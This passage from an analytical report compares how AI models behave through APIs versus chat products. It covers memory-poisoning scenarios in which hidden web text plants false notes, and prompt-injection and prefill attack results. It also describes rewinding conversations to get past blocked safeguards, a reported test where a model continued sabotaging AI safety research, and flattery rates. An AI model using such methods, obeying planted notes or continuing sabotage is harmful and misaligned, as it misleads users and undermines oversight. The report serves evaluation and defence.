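If s is 5% and u is 30%, both invented figures, the chance is 1.5% after one related conversation and 4.9% after ten. It can never exceed 5%, because the product has to save the note first. With frequent use, the outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether the product saved the note. A defence that acts only when the model reads notes has to work every time.

Ending the conversation doesn't remove the note, and the note stays in the context when the user regenerates a reply. The user has to find it among the saved memories and delete it. That is difficult if the harmful advice appears weeks later, when the user has no reason to connect it with a page the assistant once read.

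### Planted memories

In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint published a threat model of this problem, describing who could attack, how, and with what result. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* retells its main example. A web page about travel disruption contains hidden text naming a company as the official provider for emergency bookings. An assistant reads the page and saves this as a useful fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the company.

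Nothing in the final conversation looks like an attack. The user asks a normal question, the model uses a saved note as designed, and the reply contains no dangerous information, so a filter for harmful content would have nothing to detect. The harm comes from the false claim about who the official provider is, and the note no longer shows that the claim came from a stranger's web page.

The example is a scenario, so it doesn't show how often such notes occur. TechRadar says that others have demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and that Microsoft has warned about the problem. It also cites MINJA, an academic attack that planted false records in more than 95% of attempts on three models, and a January 2026 paper objecting that the conditions were idealised. In July, *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* (Pal, 2026) reported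 on GhostWriter, an attack researchers used to secretly put false memories into AI agents and influence their later replies and actions.

Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, and warns that attackers could use some of them to steal private information from users' saved memories. These memories can be more useful to an attacker than a single conversation because they bring together details that the user mentioned on many separate occasions.

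### What ChatGPT saves without a request

Planting a note is easier if the product saves notes without asking the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a study by Abhisek Dash and colleagues, examined how often ChatGPT does this. Eighty users donated their conversations, and the data of 65 of them contained 2,050 memory entries. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request from the user to remember, change or delete something.

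About 52% of the entries described something psychological, such as an emotion, a belief or an intention. The researchers classified 28% as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 7%, or roughly 140 entries, as belonging to the law's special categories of sensitive data, which include health, religion and political opinions. Because these are shares of entries rather than users, a few people with many entries could account for much of the total.

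Some entries went beyond what the user had said. When one participant asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that this person likes Nirvana. The guess is plausible, but the participant could have been asking for a friend, and the researchers rated it as weakly supported. Still, 84% of the entries shared wording with the user's conversations, so most had some basis in them.

Wording shared with the conversation wouldn't necessarily distinguish a genuine memory note from a planted one. If a user pastes a document into a conversation and ChatGPT saves a false claim from it, the note will match the conversation closely. To detect that, researchers would have to check whether the words came from the user or the document.

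The study didn't look for attacks, and its participants were volunteers who may not be typical of ChatGPT's users. The 96% figure suggests that ChatGPT stored most notes without anyone first deciding that the information was worth keeping, although users still have some control because they can review and delete what it has saved. If ChatGPT also saves information from files and web pages automatically, it could store text written by an outsider in the same way.

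### Checking notes before the model uses them

One remedy would be to ask users to approve every memory entry. Participants with any entries had about 32 on average, nearly all started by ChatGPT, so the average participant would have had to answer around 30 extra questions. That is a modest number over a long period, but people who approve dozens of harmless entries may stop reading them carefully.

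Forcepoint proposes asking the user only about suspicious notes. The software would store each note with its source, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. Wording meant to direct future behaviour would raise the score, as would a company, contact or web address that hasn't appeared before. Notes about payments, bank details or security contacts would score higher whatever their source. If a new note contradicted an existing one, for example about the official travel provider, the software would hold the new note until the user decided.

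The record of the source is probably the most useful part. A user who writes "from now on, answer in French" is giving a legitimate instruction, but an attacker would use the same kind of language. If the software scored wording alone, it would either question the user constantly or let some attacks through. If it has a record that the words came from a web page, it can treat them more strictly. The contradiction check has a narrower use because it can't detect a false claim on a subject the assistant has no earlier notes about.

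TechRadar points out that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how the model treats a false note that gets through. An agent still treats its memories as its own experience rather than as outside input. Showing the source next to each note in the context might make the model more cautious, but an attacker could then try to make the source look trustworthy. Until products make such checks, users can review their saved memories from time to time, though many never open that page.

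## Developers' own tests of the same model in different products

When a large AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing its pre-release tests and their results. Some tests cover the model alone, and others include parts of a product. A system card can therefore show how the same model responds to the same requests on two different surfaces, which a report of a single flaw can't.

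Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Fable and Mythos are two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards for subjects such as cybersecurity, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers gets Mythos, which lacks some of those safeguards.

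### What the tests vary

The cards vary the surface, the safeguards and the number of attempts, but rarely all three in one test.

| Test | Surface | Safeguards outside the model | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, in single messages and in conversations | API without a system prompt, and claude.ai (Anthropic's chat site) | Left out in July and September; active for Fable on claude.ai in June | No results for repeated tries |
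| Malicious coding requests | Claude Code, with its usual system prompt | Left out | 10 per request |
| Prompt injection in coding and in desktop control | Test environments | On and off | 200 per scenario |
| Prompt injection in a web browser | Claude Cowork | On and off | 10 per scenario |

The tests of harmful requests concern misuse by the user, and the prompt injection tests concern attacks by an outsider.

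### Harmful requests on the API and on claude.ai

For the single-message test, Anthropic uses harmful prompts from 16 areas of its usage policy, in seven languages, and measures the share of replies that don't help with the harm. It sends the prompts through the API with no system prompt, and through claude.ai with a nearly final version of that site's system prompt. In July and September, both runs left out the live filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products, so the difference between each model's two columns below comes mostly from the system prompt.

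| Test | Opus 5, API | Opus 5, claude.ai | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5.1, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful single messages: harmless replies | 96.34% | 98.54% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless single messages: refusals | 0.09% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Conversations on child safety: appropriate throughout | 86% | 99% | 84% | 100% |
| Conversations on suicide and self-harm: appropriate throughout | 69% | 90% | 60% | 94% |
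| Conversations on elections: appropriate throughout | 91% | 91% | 90% | 88% |

The share of harmful replies to single messages was lower on claude.ai than through the API for both models. It fell from 5.33% to 0.47% for Fable 5.1, a factor of about eleven, and from 3.66% to 1.46% for Opus 5, a factor of two and a half. Opus 5 therefore had the lower rate through the API, but Fable 5.1 had the lower rate on claude.ai.

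The comparison between claude.ai and the API is cleaner for Fable 5.1, because that model always reasons before it answers on both. Opus 5 always reasons on claude.ai, but its API figure averages runs with and without reasoning, so the two conditions differ in reasoning as well as in the system prompt.

The system prompt also makes the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless messages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API and about one in 300 on claude.ai.

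Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, so its 5.33% failure rate doesn't mean that it answered one in twenty requests for a weapon. In one case, the model declined to name a dose but then gave specific details about how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades this test strictly and counts such replies as failures even when they discourage drug use.

### Conversations are harder than single messages

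For the conversation tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe an invented user's personality, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Each subject has its own grading rules, so the scores of 60% for self-harm and 84% for child safety don't show that the model handles self-harm worse.

Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.30% of single messages about suicide and self-harm through the API, but it handled only 60% of the conversations appropriately. Part of this gap comes from the grading, because "appropriate throughout" is a higher standard than "harmless". But Anthropic's reviewers also found two problems that a test with one message per request can't detect. The model sometimes helped before the user's intent was clear, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

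The conversation results are much less precise than the single-message ones. Anthropic reports a margin of error of plus or minus 14 percentage points for the 60% figure, which would fit a test of about 50 conversations. The gain on claude.ai is too large to be due to chance, but chance may explain smaller differences between models.

The claude.ai system prompt made no clear difference to either model on elections, possibly because its instructions address particular failures. In July, after seeing how Opus 5 handled conversations about self-harm, Anthropic added instructions to keep replies short, avoid naming methods, and make clear that Claude can't diagnose mental health conditions. Instructions like these would have little effect on how a model responds to a request about fake campaign accounts.

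The way Anthropic wrote the prompt also affects what readers can conclude from the gains. The company looked for failures before release, changed the claude.ai prompt to address them, and reported how well the model did with the changed prompt. If it used the same requests to find the failures and to measure the results, the improvement will be larger on those requests than on new ones. A stricter design would set some requests aside until the prompt was final.

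A misuser can also choose the API, which doesn't include the claude.ai prompt. Anthropic encourages API developers to add similar instructions, but a developer who wants harmful answers won't. The remaining safeguards are the model's training and the live filters, and the July and September figures don't include the filters.

### Scores that move between cards

Fable 5 appears in all three cards. Its score on single harmful messages sent through the API was 96.94% each time. On claude.ai it was 98.51% in June and July and 99.54% in September, so the share of harmful replies fell by about two thirds even though the model had already been released. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its tests. But the API score stayed the same, so a change in the claude.ai set-up, such as a newer system prompt, seems at least as likely.

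A model's score can also fall from one card to the next. In Claude Code, Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious requests according to the July card and 83.6% according to the September card. Comparisons are therefore safest between columns of the same card.

Products keep changing after a card appears. Anthropic calls its June results for Fable 5 a snapshot, because it updates system prompts and filters on a different schedule from models. Poireault (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, that Fable 5 had a new classifier meant to stop the jailbreak technique that had led to American export controls. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology questions by about 85%, because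 too many had stopped legitimate work.

New models follow almost as quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that the card for that release keeps the same chapters on harmful requests and prompt injection.

### Inserted replies, rewinding and visible reasoning

The June card reports that Mythos 5 is somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. According to a footnote, the test covered whole replies that the tester inserted earlier in the conversation, which API developers can still do. It didn't cover half-written final replies, a technique that Anthropic considers more powerful and had withdrawn months earlier.

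The measurement comes from an automated audit, in which one model investigates another. The investigator ran about 2,900 sessions based on about 1,450 scenarios. It could write the system prompt and the user's messages, insert replies attributed to the tested model, and return to an earlier point in the conversation. A third model scored the behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10. On inserted replies, Mythos 5 did about as badly as Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, and worse than Opus 4.8. These scores are useful for ranking models, but they don't measure how often a real misuser would succeed.

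The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a similar test for different reasons. It gave each model a record in which the model appeared to have begun sabotaging AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Without such a record, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research. The institute was concerned that a model might start misbehaving on its own and then continue, or that one misbehaving copy might pass text to other copies and lead them to misbehave too. It also cautioned that a model may never encounter such a record in real use.

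Going back to an earlier point in a conversation is similar to using the edit button in a chat product, and Anthropic has not treated it the same way in all its tests of its cybersecurity safeguards. In a bug bounty run with the security company Gray Swan, people tried to get past the safeguards for a reward. They worked in Claude Code, had no direct API access, and couldn't go back after the safeguards had blocked them. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Only two succeeded, each on a single task. Anthropic gives the ban on going back as one reason for limited confidence in this result.

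In the second test, an automated attacker could take up to 400 turns and go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7, each with its own standard safeguards at the time. The bounty used different tasks and attackers, so comparing the two tests doesn't show how much going back helps. Anthropic could find out by running the automated attacker again without that option.

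The June card also reports that in some tests of Mythos 5, including a few on child safety, the visible summary of the reasoning contained sensitive material that the final answer correctly left out. The card doesn't say how often this happened. The claude.ai system prompt largely solved this and similar problems. Anthropic planned further protections for the reasoning, and advised developers not to show the summaries where children or malicious users might see them.

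### Prompt injection by attempt and by scenario

Prompt injection results depend even more on the interface. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded in a coding setting, even with 200 attempts per scenario. In a graphical setting, where the model operates a computer through the screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

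The 17.8% is the share of attempts that succeed, while the 78.6% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. Anthropic's later tests of this kind have 14 scenarios. If this one did too, 78.6% is 11 scenarios and 57.1% is eight. If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly break all 14 scenarios. No attempt succeeded in three of them, so the chance must have varied.

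The July card gives both measures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The table shows the results with reasoning turned on. In the browser test, "safeguards" means auto mode, which checks incoming material for hidden instructions and checks the model's actions before they take effect. In the other two tests, it means only the check on incoming material.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
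|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: attempts | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Coding: scenarios | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Desktop control: attempts | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Desktop control: scenarios | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser: attempts | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Browser: scenarios | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In desktop control without safeguards, the number of broken scenarios fell from 11 for Opus 4.6 to seven for Opus 4.8 and one for Opus 5, within six months. The trend is probably real, but the attacker may have changed, since the June card traces its desktop attacker back only to the card for Opus 4.7. The coding attacker had trained against Sonnet 4.6, among other models, so it was probably not the one that had failed completely against Opus 4.6. The rise in coding from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 7.03% for Opus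 4.8 therefore doesn't prove that the newer model was weaker.

The Opus 5 results show why both measures matter. For Opus 5, the success rate per attempt was almost the same in coding (0.56%) and in desktop control (0.54%). In coding, the roughly 45 successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). In desktop control, all 15 successes came from one scenario.

The more useful figure depends on the attacker. The rate per attempt roughly applies to someone who sends one email to thousands of people, while the rate per scenario is closer for someone who keeps trying to reach one company's assistant. Even then, allowing 200 attempts is generous to the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking, and that repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed.

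Safeguards sometimes appear to make a model worse when results are judged by the number of scenarios broken. For Opus 4.8 in desktop control, they raised that number from seven to eight, even though they lowered the share of attempts that succeeded. Anthropic found a similar pattern for Mythos 5 in coding and traced it to scenarios that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. Chance can easily produce a change that small.

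The effect of reasoning also varied by setting. With reasoning on, the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. A tester who looked at only one setting would have wrongly predicted the effect of reasoning in the other.

### The same models against a stronger attacker

The coding attacker is Shade, a program made by Gray Swan. It learns from its successes and failures against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic measures how well it does against the new model. In September Anthropic reported results for the existing version and for a stronger one, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions used the same 40 scenarios.

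| Model, with reasoning on | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%; 7 of 40 | 19.47%; 36 of 40 | 15.76%; 35 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%; 27 of 40 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |

Each cell gives the share of successful attempts and then the number of broken scenarios. Against Sonnet 5, attempts succeeded about 65 times as often with the stronger attacker, although the model and the scenarios were the same. In July the published rate for Opus 5 had been 0.56%. Less than six weeks later there was a test in which nine attempts in ten succeeded. (The September results for Opus 5 include replies from an older model, to which Anthropic's filters rerouted some requests, but attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself.)

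Neither figure is the true rate. The older attacker had learned on other models, so the July result probably overstates Opus 5's safety against someone who studied it directly. The stronger attacker had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, which real attackers can't do. Anthropic considers that an extreme assumption but has still made the stronger attacker its main coding test.

The safeguards on Opus 5 would help a great deal against an attacker who has one attempt, but very little against one who has 200. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts. With 200 attempts, that attacker still broke all 40 scenarios, as it had without them.

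The September card also corrects an error. Gray Swan had labelled some tests of the Claude 5 models "without thinking", but the models had been reasoning because Anthropic had changed the API's default for requests that don't specify the setting. In July, Opus 5 had therefore seemed equally safe in desktop control with reasoning on or off. In the corrected test, 3.57% of attempts succeeded with reasoning off and 0.18% with it on.

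The browser test has a different weakness. Anthropic developed its September attacks by testing them on Opus 4.7, then used them unchanged on newer models. A fixed set like this measures resistance to known attacks, and a developer can also adjust its safeguards to the set. In June, 29.7% of browser attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 without safeguards, and 6.5% succeeded with the safeguards then in use. Anthropic responded by developing better safeguards, tested them on the same 129 scenarios, and reported a 0% success rate for the attacks. It was still planning to add those safeguards to its products at that point, so users didn't yet have the protection behind the best figure in the table.

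Even if no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, attackers might still be able to succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit doesn't apply to new kinds of attack.

These weaknesses matter less for the comparison between claude.ai and the API. Anthropic used the same requests on both surfaces, which isolates the effect of the surface fairly well even if the requests are too easy or too hard. The prompt injection tests use different scenarios and attackers for coding, desktop control and browsing, so they can't show how much of the difference between those settings comes from the surface.

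### How other developers' models compare

OpenAI and Google also publish cards for their models, but percentages from different companies' cards are comparable only if the tests match. Anthropic's cards include one shared test, a prompt injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. People competed to attack leading models, and Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on many of them for the benchmark.

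The July version of the benchmark had 1,130 attacks. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in that test. Among models from other companies, Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%. By September the benchmark had 1,804 attacks, and the rate was 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The lowest rate among other companies' models was then 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

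Claude models clearly did better, but the conditions weren't equal. In July, Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while it tested the other companies' models in their public versions, possibly with hidden protections. That difference would favour the competitors. On the other hand, attacks work best on the models they were developed against. Anthropic now leaves out models that were targets in the recent competitions, including some of its own, because their results would look worse for that reason alone.

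The benchmark covers attacks by outsiders on somebody's assistant. It doesn't measure whether a chat site refuses harmful requests more often than the API behind it, so readers can't tell from the cards whether the instructions in ChatGPT or Gemini make as much difference as those in claude.ai.

### Features without a test of their own

None of the three cards has a section on file upload, memory or regeneration. The prompt injection tests include documents and web pages, but only as places where an outsider hides instructions. They don't measure whether a user gets more help with a harmful request by putting it in a file. To test memory, a developer would have to plant a note and track its effect in later conversations.

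Regeneration would be the easiest gap to fill, because Anthropic already collects some of the data. In the Claude Code test, it ran each of 61 malicious requests ten times, and Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time. The 59 runs in which the model didn't refuse could have come from as few as six requests or as many as 59, and the published average would be the same.

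## Independent comparisons of APIs with chat products

Anthropic can compare claude.ai with its API because it knows which model, instructions and filters each one uses. Outside researchers can see only what any customer sees, but in 2026 six teams of them published audits that tested live chat products and the closest matching APIs with the same material.

Journalists had noticed earlier that answers from an API and a chat product could differ. In Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, a reporter describes asking Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Through the API, Claude declined to answer and wrote that there were reasonable arguments on several sides, while Anthropic's chatbot firmly rejected the idea. One reply from each can't show whether the difference was due to the interface or to chance, so an audit needs many questions and preferably several runs of each.

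Wang and colleagues call the underlying problem context validity, meaning whether a measurement made in one setting holds in another. They take the idea from psychology, where a test has ecological validity if its results predict how people behave in ordinary life. A test can lack ecological validity because its questions, task, or setting are unrealistic. Benchmarks have improved mostly in their questions and tasks, but testers still usually run them through an API.

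### Accuracy and consistency on ordinary questions

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent 1,458 test items to seven systems, five times through each interface. The systems were GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash in two modes.

The team tried to remove every difference except the surface. They entered each question in a new chat in a fresh browser profile, with memory and other personalisation turned off. They also turned off tools in ChatGPT and Claude, and told Gemini not to search the web because they couldn't disable its search. Their software waited until all the sessions were ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so an update was unlikely to affect only one surface. The researchers converted all the replies to plain text and graded them in the same way.

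All seven systems were less accurate in the chat product than through the API. The gap ranged from 1.9 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The chat products were also less consistent. When asked the same question twice, a system was right both times or wrong both times in 96.9% of cases through the API and 94.8% in the chat product.

The seven systems also ranked differently through their APIs than in their chat products. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean unrelated orders. This average should be read with some care, because small differences can easily reorder systems with similar scores. On a general knowledge test where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was only 0.11. On another test, where scores ran from about 12%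 to 63%, it was 0.96. A buyer can therefore trust an API ranking more when the systems' scores are far apart.

The widest gap was in flattery. The benchmark for it uses posts from people who ask whether they behaved badly, and pairs each post with a version that reverses who was at fault. A model counts as flattering if it sides with the writer both times. The systems avoided this in 79.1% of pairs through the API and 67.2% in the chat product. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure fell from 72.6% to 44.2%.

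### Why the gap remains unexplained

The chat product's system prompt is the most obvious possible cause of the differences. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the companies' prompts to their API requests for five of the systems. Consistency then fell almost to the level of the chat products. Accuracy hardly changed, and the average size of the gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so this result doesn't fully rule out the real ones as a cause.

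Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight comparisons. Outsiders cannot test most of the other factors, which include the machines that run the model and any undisclosed filters.

A company's API and chat product may not use the same model. Wang and colleagues matched the models in their audit by name, documentation and release date, but companies don't generally reveal which version of the weights produced a particular chat reply. If a company used a slightly different version in its chat product, the researchers would mistake the difference between the models for an effect of the interface. Testing both products at the same time can't solve this, because they could be running different versions at that moment.

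### The effect of web search

Most people use chat products with tools on, although turning tools off makes a comparison cleaner. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) varied both the interface and web search. They put 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant three times in each of four conditions, using logged-out ChatGPT and the API version that OpenAI names as its counterpart. The questions came from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which tests whether a model recognises unsafe or unfair situations.

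| Correct answers | API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Enabling search made both the API and ChatGPT less accurate. On SafetyBench, the API's accuracy fell so much more that ChatGPT, which was behind without search, overtook it.

The BBQ result also conflicts with the larger audit. Wang and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and found ChatGPT ahead, 93.9% to 91.5%. They used paid accounts and a different sample of questions, either of which could explain the disagreement. The difference Encarnación and colleagues found on BBQ was small enough to be due to chance. Gaps of two or three points on a few hundred questions are evidently unreliable.

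Despite its name, SafetyBench is a weak test of misuse, because its questions are multiple choice and a model can recognise an unsafe act and still help someone commit it. Only six of the 4,812 replies across the two benchmarks were refusals, all on BBQ with search off. They involved four questions, three of which were refused in only one of three runs. These refusals were mistakes, since the questions were harmless and only mentioned age, religion or race. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if resubmitting the question gets past it, which is a fair point about dangerous requests but does not apply to these questions.

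### Long conversations about delusions

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ChatGPT encourages users who are slipping into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user and started each conversation with one of 14 opening messages. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each answered all 14 through both the API and the ChatGPT interface, which gave 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

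Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two of them graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (disagreeing, calming, changing the subject and referring the user to help). They scored each instance from 1 to 3, and the table shows the average total per turn.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
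|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Helpful | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to help only | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat product, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the chat product, but its two harmful scores differ by less than the standard error of either one. The evidence that the effect reversed for GPT-5 is therefore weaker than the evidence that the interface mattered for GPT-4o.

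GPT-4o's advantage in ChatGPT also faded. At the start, it reinforced delusions less and escalated less than the API version, but the two converged after about 15 turns. An audit that stopped after five turns would have made ChatGPT look much more protective than it was over the whole conversation.

OpenAI's documentation described the two API versions as the ones used in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues list several ways the API and ChatGPT could still differ, including extra training, filters and compressed weights. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and nothing indicated that the API did the same. If that happened in these tests, some of the ChatGPT replies attributed to GPT-4o came from another model.

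The API itself also changed. When a separate project, SpiralBench, tested GPT-5 through the same API address in August 2025, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about tenfold on the same 14 openings. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by roughly as much. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two dates, so a difference in test set-up probably didn't cause the reversal. The model's name hadn't changed, so a developer who relied on the August result would have had no warning.

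The study is small, and its grading is rough. The two human graders' scores correlated at only 0.41 for individual behaviours, and at 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals. The main findings held with either grader's scores and with GPT-5's.

### Questions about suicide

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger audit on a narrower subject in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, asking each question 100 times through the API and 100 times through the consumer app, for a total of 30,000 replies. Thirteen clinicians had earlier rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly.

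| Share of replies that answered directly | API | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| High-risk questions | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very-high-risk questions | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| All questions, Gemini only | 71.0% | 76.7% |

The last two risk categories matter most, because a direct answer isn't always bad. When someone asks for advice about suicidal thoughts, a reply that gives a crisis line counts as direct, and withholding it would be a failure. For the riskiest questions, the API gave direct answers more than five times as often as the chat products did. Gemini was the exception overall, as its chat product gave direct answers slightly more often than its API.

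The measurement in this audit is stronger than in the others. GPT-4o mini classified the replies without being told which model or interface had produced them, and its labels matched those of human coders in 289 of 300 cases. The team also checked whether accessing Claude through Amazon's cloud service added filtering.

The very-high-risk results are narrower than the number of replies suggests, because they come from only six questions, each repeated 500 times across the five models. The repetition shows precisely how the systems treat those six questions, but it does not show how they would treat others. Some of the gap may also have nothing to do with caution, since in two of the paper's examples of indirect replies, a web search had failed to find an answer.

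None of the API requests used a system prompt. Cantor and colleagues regard this as a cautious assumption and expect results for most apps built on an API to fall between the two columns. An app whose developer adds no protections would have results close to the API figures, even if its users are children.

### Judges who disagree about moderation

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) has a similar main finding but weaker evidence. During one week in October 2025, the team sent 100 sensitive statements and questions about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and crime to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the chat website. Judges then decided which of the two replies was more moderated, counting warnings and evasive answers as well as refusals.

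| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators together | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

GPT-4o's figures are the share of pairs in which one reply was more moderated than the other, although the paper's abstract presents them as the share of replies that were moderated. With 100 pairs, a split of 18 to 13 could easily be chance. Even a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would arise about one time in eight if the API and the chat product were equally strict. The human annotators saw almost no difference.

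Only Claude's judgements show a large gap, and they often differed from those of the other judges. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.28 between pairs of judges for decisions about moderation. A trained classifier that labelled each reply separately also found that ChatGPT's website was stricter than its API, but it found the reverse for Gemini, labelling 78% of website replies and 89% of API replies as moderated.

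Another difference was where the researchers put a sentence telling the model that it was an expert at responding to statements. They sent it as a system prompt in the API and put it at the start of the user's message on the website. Developers train models to treat those two positions differently, so the placement could account for some of the gap. The study had no harmless questions for comparison, so it can't show whether the websites were stricter about sensitive subjects or added more caveats to everything.

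### A simulated misuser

The tests so far used direct questions or a vulnerable user, but a misuser who gets a refusal will keep trying. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) simulated this through both APIs and chat products in *Online Harms AI Audit*, running 420 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in May and June 2026. The audit was part of a debate over Bill C-34, a proposed Canadian law on online harms, which the researchers argue should cover chatbots.

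They chose ten harmful goals from six of the bill's categories, including incitement to violence, help with terrorism and encouraging a child to self-harm. They left out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons. For each goal, an open-source language model played a determined user and adapted its messages over up to 20 turns. A second model judged the replies. An attempt succeeded if the product didn't refuse and its reply scored at least four out of five for both detail and persuasiveness. The team made three attempts per goal in English and three in French, for a total of 60 on each surface.

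| Product | Successes through the API | Successes in the chat product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 37 of 60 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Gemini | 37 of 60 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Claude | 1 of 60 (2%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Meta AI | No public API at the time | 3 of 60 (5%) |

Results differed far more between companies than between APIs and chat products. For Gemini and Claude, the gap between the API and the chat product is small enough that it could be chance. All four successes in Claude's chat product came from one category, help finding tools to make non-consensual intimate images. The audit therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's own finding that claude.ai gives fewer harmful replies than its API. The audit also used different requests and, on the API side, a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

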